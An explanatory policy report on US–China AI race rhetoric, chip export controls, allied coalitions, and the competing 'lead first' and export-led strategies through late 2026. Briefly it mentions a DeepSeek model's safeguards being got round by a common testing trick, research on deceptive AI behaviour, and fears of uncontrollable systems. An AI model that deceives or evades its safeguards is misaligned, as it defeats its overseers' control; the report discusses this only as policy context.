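# AI race rhetoric, export-control coalitions and agreed limits between rivals

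## The two claims about race rhetoric and what they refer to

American officials and technology executives often describe artificial intelligence (AI) development as a race against China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates this idea to 2017, when China's State Council announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In this report, a race narrative is a public account of AI as a contest between states that one side will win and the other will lose.

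According to one common argument, the race narrative helps export controls but ruins the chances of the United States and China agreeing to limits on AI. Export controls are legal limits on selling or servicing listed goods, software or technology abroad. The United States and some of its allies use them to keep the most advanced computer chips out of China. American and Chinese officials have also begun to talk about whether the two countries could accept any restrictions on AI together.

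### Why states can withhold advanced chips

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres. The usual word for these chips and data centres is compute. Making the chips takes many steps, and at most three firms in the world can do the work at several of them.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) outlines how the chips are made. American companies design most of them, and Nvidia's designs alone made up over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025. Nvidia sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of memory that comes mainly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC and the memory makers depend on toolmakers.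 Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most complex tool, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print features smaller than a virus onto silicon.

Japan matters for the wider range of chipmaking equipment. American, Japanese and Dutch firms together hold 90 percent of that market, according to a US government figure cited in *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a paper by the advocacy group American Compass.

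A country cut off from one of these steps has to rebuild it, which is slow. China is trying to do this. Huawei's Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and, by Epoch AI's count, were about 6 percent of the AI chips sold in 2025. The United States does not control all the steps either. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that any country, including the United States, would find it extremely hard and costly to bring the whole chain home. To withhold chips effectively, the United States therefore needs a denial coalition, which is a group of states that jointly withhold a technology from a rival. In this case the technology is advanced chips and the tools that make them.

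### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued two rules on China's access to advanced computing, summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters now needed a licence to send high-performance chips, or computers containing them, to China. For some items, this applied even if a foreign company had made the product. Exporters also needed a licence to send equipment to any Chinese plant that made sufficiently advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the calculating, the threshold was the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or finer; two types of memory had separate thresholds. If a Chinese company owned the plant, officials would refuse the licence by default. American citizens and firms also needed a licence to help such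 a plant make chips.

The bureau gave military reasons for the rules, including weapons of mass destruction and faster battlefield decisions, and also cited human rights abuses. Officials had a broader aim too. At a briefing six days later, they linked the rules to remarks by Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, about keeping "as large of a lead as possible", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). Earlier restrictions had mostly applied to named companies or military users, but these applied to China as a whole, as the analyst Gregory Allen told The Wire China, and were meant to limit what China could do in future more than to cripple it immediately.

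The Commerce Department had briefed and consulted close allies, but the United States imposed the controls alone. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey of allied export law by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a U.S. official telling Reuters that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". A Chinese chipmaker that cannot buy an American tool will look for a Dutch or Japanese one.

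The Netherlands and Japan did join, in part. In June 2023 the Netherlands issued a regulation requiring licences to export chipmaking equipment it had not previously controlled, and the same year Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment. They acted under their own laws because the existing international body for such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was of little use. It coordinates controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, but every member, including Russia, must consent before an item is added, and its founding document rules out measures directed at any one state. So no treaty obliges an ally to keep advanced chip tools from China. Each government has to decide that the sacrifice is worth making or give way to American pressure.

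Even with allied help, export controls have not kept all restricted chips out of China. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Washington has also shifted its own policy, tightening the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosening them later that year.

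### Three meanings of "race"

People who say there is an AI race may be making a description (both sides are racing), a forecast (whoever wins will gain lasting dominance), or a prescription (we must win). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes all three claims. As quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), the plan opens by placing the United States in a race for global dominance, predicts that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits, and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win.

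The three can occur separately. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Transformer history, uses the word almost purely as a description. He says Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress", meaning efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. American companies meanwhile spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. If the two sides have different goals, it is not obvious that one of them must lose.

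Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, come close to the forecast but reject the prescription. They grant that the strategic advantages of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "are potentially enormous", but they think that racing to build it before anyone knows how to control it would be reckless. They also hedge the forecast by arguing that AI leads tend to erode through copying and espionage. The unhedged version holds that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on every rival.

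Many in the Trump White House accepted the prescription without that forecast. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser there, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. The administration still meant to win, and David Sacks, then its AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". That is a goal about market share, which a country could gain, lose and regain.

Pascal and Hwang (2019) took an intermediate position in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*. They wanted the United States to lead in AI and took the rivalry with China seriously, but they objected to the race frame, partly because they could not see what "winning" would consist of.

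Most of the fear comes from the forecast that the winner will dominate everyone else permanently. Ministers have already seen American and Chinese firms compete hard in cars and solar panels, but a minister who believes the forecast has a reason to give up a great deal of trade and never to slow down.

### The two claims

The argument about race rhetoric contains two claims, which people who make it tend to run together.

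The first claim is that fear of a rival's AI makes allies willing to restrict exports even when doing so hurts them. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, recalls that when the United States persuaded Japan to restrict exports of its chipmaking tools in 2023, some policymakers and executives in Tokyo worried about provoking Beijing and about Japanese firms that relied heavily on Chinese customers. According to this claim, alarm about a Chinese lead outweighs such worries. Advocates of export controls appeal to this alarm. CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven* (2026), the notice for a round table of American and European experts, calls allied cooperation essential to keeping the American edge in "the artificial intelligence race".

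The second claim is that the same fear puts agreed limits out of reach. Agreed limits are restrictions on AI development or use that rivals jointly accept through negotiation. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. For example, Washington might withhold chips to protect its military lead. Beijing takes this as an attempt to hold China down and spends more on its own chips, and Washington then treats the spending as proof that it was right to worry. Arbel and Tokson think race talk starts this cycle. In their view, nobody can seriously consider cooperation on safety standards or agreements on military AI while the only question is who finishes first.

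The claims are separate because they concern different people. The coalition depends on what officials in The Hague, Tokyo and Seoul believe about China, whereas agreed limits depend on what officials in Washington and Beijing believe about each other. A warning that alarms the US Senate might not worry a Dutch trade minister, or the reverse. The narrative could also fail at an earlier step, by not making anyone more afraid than they already were.

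The existence of a coalition is by itself weak evidence for the first claim, because the United States can sometimes compel allies it cannot persuade. It does this through extraterritorial controls, which one state applies to companies based in other states. In December 2024 it extended its rules to certain foreign chipmaking tools containing any chip of American origin. Since American machines help make practically every chip, CSIS reads this as covering effectively all chips. It is therefore hard to tell from outside whether an ally complies because it fears China or because it fears Washington.

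Either claim could be true or false whatever the truth of the other, and the four combinations point to different policies.

| | Fear puts agreed limits out of reach | Fear leaves agreed limits possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear makes allies bear the cost** | Governments face a real choice: keep the alarm and the coalition and give up on limits, or calm the language and accept weaker denial for a chance of limits. | Governments can have both. They can keep warning about China, hold the coalition together and use its pressure as leverage in negotiation. |
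| **Fear does little to move allies** | Race talk does harm and no good. Governments should drop it and hold allies by compensation, legal pressure or narrower military concerns. | The wording hardly matters. Governments should work on allies' commercial losses and on the practical obstacles to an agreement. |

The truth about each claim is probably more complicated than a yes or no. Fear might bring an ally into the coalition but fail to keep it there as the losses grow. It might also rule out some kinds of agreement but not others, so it helps to define "agreement" precisely.

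### Three grades of agreement

The most modest grade is talks and hotlines. The parties promise to meet, or to call each other when something goes wrong, and neither gives up anything it wanted to do. Examples are the US–China dialogue and the channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives their terms.

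Under a limit without checks, each side says it will refrain from something, and the other has to take its word or rely on its own spies. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It is a limit of this kind, at least as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

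Verified limits add verification, the methods each party uses to check that the others keep an agreement. For AI, this might mean inspectors who count the chips in a data centre, or devices that record how the chips are used. Verified limits are the hardest kind of agreement for frightened governments to accept, since each must let its rival inspect facilities it considers vital. They also do the most to reassure those governments, because a government that can see its rival holding back has less reason to assume the worst. The claim that fear makes agreement impossible is therefore much harder to defend for talks and hotlines, where a single meeting is evidence against it, than for verified limits.

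### The position in December 2026

Washington is still tightening its restrictions on China's access to chips. In mid-November, just before Trump met Xi, it moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported. Nvidia has stopped shipping the older Hopper chips that it had permission to sell to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in a single quarter, according to Betz (2026) in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. The export-control coalition is under strain. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, is about to appeal directly to Congress against a bill that would tighten controls on ASML, as The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported. Washington and Beijing are holding talks but have no verified limits. They have an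 understanding on military AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how it would work.

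## The case for denying China chips and building a lead first

Some people think Washington is right both to restrict China's access to chips and to talk to Beijing. They want the United States and its allies to first use export controls to get well ahead of China in AI, use part of that lead to make their own systems safe, and then negotiate from strength. The fullest statement of this view is *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its recommendations would benefit Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors.

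Supporters of this strategy believe AI will soon be powerful enough to change the balance of power between states. Compute is the main thing a country needs to build such AI, and democracies control the supply. If American and Chinese developers are nearly level, both will skimp on safety. A wide lead, which Anthropic puts at 12 to 24 months, would give the leader time to be careful and better terms in negotiations.

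### Where the idea came from

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AGI would arrive as soon as 2027 (Kannegieter, 2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he compared the military effect of superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with much better technology won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated researchers would do decades of weapons development in a few years.

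He also thought the lead would matter for safety. Developers might need to stop for six months at a critical moment to check that they could control their systems. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do this, whereas one two months ahead would have no margin.

Aschenbrenner did not expect chip controls to secure this lead. He thought China could probably make good enough chips, build power plants faster than the United States and steal American algorithms, so he put more weight on security at American labs.

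In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente strategy" for democracies. A coalition of them would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking tools. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition in exchange for the benefits. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

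Three months later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the American frontier, Amodei predicted in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips. He argued that the world would be bipolar if China could get those chips and unipolar, at least for a time, if it could not. In the unipolar case, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* objected that these are not the only choices. Amodei's two outcomes leave out a world in which both countries have the chips and accept limits on what they do with them.

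### Would a lead in AI be a lead in power?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with 10 million working on military strategy, another 10 million making drones, and so on. He thinks a state three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He and Anthropic also fear what AI could do inside a dictatorship. Dictators have always depended on people who sometimes refuse orders, and AI could end that dependence.

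The evidence is strongest for hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws by itself and combine them into attacks. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A government that got such a model first could do a great deal of damage with it.

It is harder to get from there to general military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing weapons such as drones. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* (2025), Chhabra, who runs national security policy at Anthropic and held a senior technology post in the Biden White House, said one of his biggest worries was that American manufacturing would not be ready to use what AI made possible. Amodei likewise argued in the DeepSeek essay that if the two countries had equally good AI, China might pull ahead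 because of its industrial base. That base would presumably still matter if China's models were a year behind, so a 12-month lead in models may give the US less than a 12-month lead in military power.

Advocates of this position also disagree about how large the advantage would be. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* contrasts Amodei's "robust military superiority" with Aschenbrenner's talk of a decisive advantage. Amodei's weaker claim can still support the case for a lead, since a government could reasonably want superiority without expecting to dominate the world.

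### Do chip controls produce the lead?

AI models get predictably better as developers use more compute to train them. In Amodei's illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Better methods make each level cheaper to reach, but companies then spend the savings on training smarter models. Finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. Anthropic concludes that clever engineering cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

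The small American lead in AI models is awkward for this argument, which assumes that chips matter a great deal. Anthropic puts the best American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, even though one analysis it cites projects that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Anthropic answers that Chinese labs cheat by using smuggled chips, renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, and training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. This is plausible, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate supports part of it. But distillation also weakens the case for relying on chip controls, because a lab that can copy a model's abilities from its outputs does not need as much compute as the lab that developed them. Anthropic replies that distillation still takes a minimum amount of compute, and it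 also wants the government to act against distillation directly.

It does not estimate how many months each of these measures would add, so the figure of 12 to 24 months is better read as a target than a forecast. Reaching that target also depends on nobody stealing the models outright. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, Amodei said that keeping state spies away from the best models for two years would be "quite challenging".

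Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, is much harsher in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, where he accuses the company of unfounded confidence in its beliefs and of refusing to consider evidence against them. One passage in Anthropic's paper lends him some support. It quotes Chinese executives who say that the controls hurt, but suggests that the Chinese officials and state media who call the controls futile are probably trying to influence American policy. That may well be true, but Chinese executives who want to buy American chips also have motives.

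Supporters of the controls admit that even successful ones would work only for a while. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that controls could slow autocracies down for a few years at most. Chhabra sees almost no chance of stopping China from developing its own chips, and thinks the controls matter for the next few years because transformative AI is likely to arrive in that time. If it arrives later, the controls would help much less. Amodei would still keep them because he expects China to build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips in the meantime.

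The controls also depend on allies. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that members of a democratic coalition share chips and chipmaking tools freely, defend one another against hostile AI and deny the supply chain to adversaries. He wants membership to become steadily more attractive and exclusion a greater disadvantage. This gives allies a reason to cooperate besides fear of China, but it is unclear how much it would add for the Netherlands or Japan, which can already buy American chips. Amodei supports the MATCH Act, the bill that the Dutch prime minister is fighting, and does not discuss compensating companies such as ASML for lost Chinese sales.

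### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

Advocates of controls say a lead would make it easier for companies and governments to be cautious. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Amodei had seen this happen in American debates over AI laws, where opponents said that if the United States slowed down, China would pull ahead. He told ChinaTalk that this argument was "absolutely correct".

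This is why he sees no conflict between export controls and safety. If a country stays ahead by holding its rival back rather than by speeding up, its developers have more time to be careful. With a two-year lead, he suggested, the United States could "maybe" spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. He did not think a lead of more than two years was feasible.

The size of the lead matters a great deal, because six months is a quarter of a two-year lead and half of a 12-month one. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated a lead of several months, which might not cover the six months.

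Anthropic argues that close races damage safety, but its evidence is weaker than its argument. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government centre also found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This shows that Chinese safeguards are worse, but not that a close race made them worse. A lab that had fallen two years behind might neglect safety even more to catch up.

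American companies would still race each other if the country had a lead over China. Amodei answers that, unlike rival states, they can all be put under one law. In June 2026 he proposed such a law, modelled on aviation safety. It would require independent testers to examine the most powerful models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. This would be a way to use the lead for safety. But in January Amodei had complained that American policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and regulation. If they adopted only the controls, the country would have a lead but no rule requiring anyone to use it for safety.

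Other parts of the argument make that use less likely. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, so an early lead may grow into a lasting one. If so, every month of lead is valuable, and a government will be reluctant to give up six of them. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the United States should not make it a close race, and argued for keeping as large a lead as possible rather than the later practice of holding a rival two generations behind. If the aim is always a larger lead, it is hard to say when the lead is large enough to give some of it up.

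In Anthropic's own picture of success in 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China does not get the abilities released that year until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to write rules, but nobody slows down. The lead is still growing, and American labs are still releasing much more capable models. Amodei has ruled out stopping or substantially slowing AI development as untenable, and hopes instead for "a slight moderation".

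In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a reply to the entente proposal, Max Tegmark goes further and argues that if the United States races China to AGI, only the machines will win. On this view, the leader just reaches the uncontrollable system first. The months set aside for safety answer this objection only if they are enough. Aschenbrenner was fairly optimistic that they would be, but in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his forecasts, Dubach thinks that research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems has weakened the case for his optimism.

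### Would China sign from behind?

Anthropic says that talks with China are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large lead in capabilities. The lead would give Washington benefits to offer and threats to make. Amodei has explained that, under such an offer, American companies could rent model time to Chinese users for developing cancer drugs or producing energy more efficiently, while blocking requests about weapons. China would get most of the benefits without the military power. Anthropic also supports talks between American and Chinese safety experts now, before the lead is secure.

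However, a state that is behind may see an agreement as a way of keeping it there. Aschenbrenner himself called a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments that understood AGI would realise that being months behind could mean being behind forever. He was describing a tight race, but a government two years behind has even more reason to refuse a limit that stops it from catching up.

His own solution does not need China's consent, so it would not be an agreed limit in the sense used here. The United States would use its lead to enforce safety norms on everyone else. He says it did this with nuclear weapons, by offering peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accepted non-proliferation. The precedent is a poor fit, because the non-proliferation treaty stopped countries without nuclear weapons from building them but let the main US rivals, the Soviet Union and China, keep theirs.

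Amodei has been more doubtful about agreements than Anthropic's paper suggests. In 2025 he told ChinaTalk that treaties might make things 10 percent safer, which would be worth having. For anything larger, such as a pause, he thought both governments would need truly compelling evidence that AI threatened every country. A frightening demonstration could persuade them even if the United States had no lead, and a two-year American lead might not persuade either government if the danger still looked theoretical.

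By his June 2026 essay, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules at home, although he still compared AI models to aircraft and said a comparison with nuclear materials might become apt later. He limits international coordination on risk to members of the coalition. Other states could join by meeting its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. Amodei considers the Chinese Communist Party the leading example of such repression, so the party would have to change how it governs to qualify. He does not propose a more limited agreement with China if it stays outside the coalition.

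The reaction in China's state press was hostile. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and criticized Anthropic for wanting to slow China down instead of advocating dialogue. Beijing might say this in public and bargain anyway, since a newspaper article is not a negotiating position. The two governments reached their modest agreements of autumn 2026 without the United States first securing the lead that Anthropic wants, so agreements of that kind do not seem to require one. Verified limits might require a lead, but there are none yet to judge by.

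Anthropic and Amodei don't say when serious negotiations should begin, how large the lead must be first, or what the United States would then give up. This is a major gap, because on their own account the advantage is temporary. Washington has a reason to wait for better terms while its lead is growing, and so does Beijing once Chinese chipmakers start catching up. China would feel real pressure to sign only if it already accepted the most alarming American forecasts, that transformative AI will arrive before China has competitive chips of its own and that getting it late would be very damaging.

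### Does the argument need a race?

Anthropic warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, after which one side has won for good. It prefers to describe a continuing contest over who has the most capable models, who uses them most widely at home, whose technology the rest of the world runs on, and which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval. A country could be ahead in one of these and behind in another. This view also fits better with using a lead to work on safety, since losing a few months would not decide the whole contest.

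But the idea of a finish line keeps recurring. Anthropic itself writes of "a race for compute" and hopes to see democracies "winning in 2028". The lasting lead and "eternal 1991" that Amodei describes are very close to a permanent victory.

A lab without enough chips will train smaller models regardless of why the chips were withheld, but controls this broad need a justification. Chhabra recalled that in 2022 the easiest point for people to grasp was that advanced chips go into computers used to design nuclear weapons. His interviewer guessed that such work took perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the chips. That could justify restrictions on weapons laboratories, but withholding chips from a whole economy requires a much bigger claim. Chhabra answered that the more transformative one expects AI to be, the more collateral damage one should accept.

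One can argue for denying China chips and building a lead first without using the word "race" or demanding that American labs go as fast as possible. But the argument is hard to make without the forecast that leadership in AI could bring lasting dominance, which is also the part most likely to frighten Beijing.

Washington has not consistently accepted this argument either. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to tighten security as AI advanced, but Dubach lists looser export controls among the ways events have departed from that expectation.

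## The case for winning by selling American technology

The officials who loosened the controls also wanted to win the AI race. They followed an export-led strategy, based on the view that the United States wins if the world, perhaps including China, runs on American chips and models. Sacks and Krishnan were its main advocates in the White House. Nvidia and Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, made a similar case.

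In September 2025, Krishnan described the AI race as a contest over the whole "stack", meaning chips, models and the applications that people build on them, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He said of winning, "The metric is market share." Sacks said he would call it winning if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global compute in five years, MeriTalk reported. Axios noted that such shares are hard to calculate. If a Chinese company runs its own model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, the chips are American but the model is Chinese.

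Sacks and Krishnan measure the AI race by how many customers American companies have, while people who want to deny China chips measure it by how far ahead the best American models are. A country could do well on one measure while slipping on the other.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The Trump administration made this strategy official on 23 July 2025 in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), and presented it as a race. The title page reads "Winning the Race", and Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative in the opening statement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in the White House (2025) press release that winning was "non-negotiable".

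The administration wanted to win by spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards throughout the world. It hoped to turn the current American lead into what the White House called "an enduring global alliance", while keeping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. Trump issued an executive order on exporting the American AI stack the same day.

This broke with the Biden administration, whose AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up tiered licensing for advanced chips worldwide. Allies and partners objected to the rule, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. Sacks complained that officials had treated "diffusion" as a dirty word, even though diffusion was how technology companies win.

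But the plan combined exports to allies with expanded export controls on adversaries, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. Sacks held the same position at first. "The leading American semiconductor should not go to China," he said in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware. He worried more that limits on sales to everyone else would one day leave Huawei "everywhere".

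This narrower strategy of selling to everyone except China still lets a government deny China chips. Nvidia wanted to sell to China as well, and Sacks moved towards that position. Transformer reports that he argued it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

### Why sales might matter more than a lead

Microsoft's *Winning the AI race* argues that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology, such as computing, are often the ones that adopt it fastest and most widely rather than the ones that invented it. Microsoft sells AI services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning does not depend on who offers it. The argument supports using AI widely at home, but it doesn't by itself show why a country should want its rival to do the same.

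Advocates also argue that chip companies pay for their next designs out of current sales, so a company shut out of China has less to spend on staying ahead. This argument was weak in Nvidia's case in 2026. In the last quarter before Nvidia announced the end of its Hopper shipments, sales of those chips to China made up only about 2 percent of its reported revenue of $115.8 billion. A fully open Chinese market would presumably be worth far more, but Nvidia's revenue had doubled in a year, so it was not short of research money.

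Advocates also see China's dependence as leverage. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts. Software built around one company's chips is expensive to move, which gives the seller some power over its customers. But this leverage works only if China believes that Washington might cut off supplies, and a government that believes this will pay a good deal to have another supplier.

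Huang argued that export controls give Huawei a protected market. If the United States stayed out of China, he warned, "Huawei has got China covered, and Huawei has got everybody else covered." Chinese buyers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to buy local ones, and their money and feedback help Huawei improve until it can compete abroad. The Washington Examiner's *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets* frames the same case as a race, and argues that China's push for self-sufficiency sped up after the 2022 controls.

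That may be right about 2022, but selling chips again would not necessarily slow Huawei down. Beijing can protect Huawei's market itself by refusing American chips, and from 2025 it often did.

### How the argument depends on timing

Whether market share is worth more than a lead in compute depends largely on what AI will be able to do, and how soon. Suppose one country builds a system in three years that gives it lasting dominance. Chips sold to China now would help Chinese developers during those years, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2035 would hardly matter. If no such breakthrough is coming, China will eventually make good chips of its own, the gap in compute will close, and the customers lost to export controls may not come back.

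Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 whether AI would accelerate toward superintelligence or "plateau for an extended period". They argued that if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy quickly, and China is racing to build it, the United States should tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

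Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) uses the same framework to reach the opposite policy conclusion. It holds that progress from larger models "seems to have hit a wall" and that leading models have become hard to tell apart. It also cites GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that relied entirely on Chinese chips and had coding abilities close to those of American products. On this view, strict controls shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and bring the United States little benefit.

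Two months after the claim that AI progress had hit a wall, Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities are hard to reconcile with a plateau. Brookings based its case for looser controls on slow progress, so defending looser controls now requires a different argument. Fast progress need not bring lasting dominance, and if rivals can copy each advance within months, as Arbel and Tokson expect, American companies might still do better to sell.

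Wrongly selling chips and wrongly withholding them are also unequal mistakes. Washington can stop chip sales next year, but it cannot recall the chips already in Chinese data centres. Lost customers may be just as hard to recover, but losing them would be a catastrophe only for the seller. Krishnan did not think early superintelligence was a serious possibility, but for anyone who does, this difference favours caution.

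### The H20 decisions of 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with Biden's export rules. The chip was very good at inference (running a trained model), though it was not among Nvidia's best. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, after Huang lobbied the president in person. In a letter to Lutnick, security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal "a strategic misstep".

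Beijing did not take up the offer. Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy H20s and to use domestic chips or older hardware instead. Phenomenal World connects their anger to the memory of British opium imports and adds that, a few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

### The H200 decisions of 2025 and 2026

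After a summit with Xi, Trump went further and announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, a more capable Nvidia chip that companies use to train and run advanced models. Sullivan told the *New York Times* that the decision was "nuts".

In January 2026 the administration began reviewing H200 applications one by one. Under the terms Brookings lists, exports to China could not exceed 50 percent of the seller's sales to American customers, sellers had to check their buyers to prevent military use, and the government would collect 25 percent of the sale price. To make that collection possible, Nvidia had to route chips made in Taiwan through the United States, where they incurred a tariff. China approved some imports with conditions of its own, but by late February no chips had shipped.

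The Commerce Department then approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to licensing records for Nvidia and its competitor AMD released in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals date from before 11 May, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026), and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies, so these approvals seem at odds with a rule meant to prevent military use.

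On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). That month, according to press reports, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should favour Chinese chips for inference. In August Beijing let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

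*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing would not approve large imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each and wanted more. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that export rules allowed, with a total list price of over $35 billion. China's technology companies were still willing to depend on Nvidia, but their government was holding them back.

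### The reversal of November 2026

The rule on overseas data centres that the Commerce Department released on 15 November requires exporters to get a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with computing power above a set limit, equivalent to several hundred H200s. Data centres already serving such customers above that limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies, and formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

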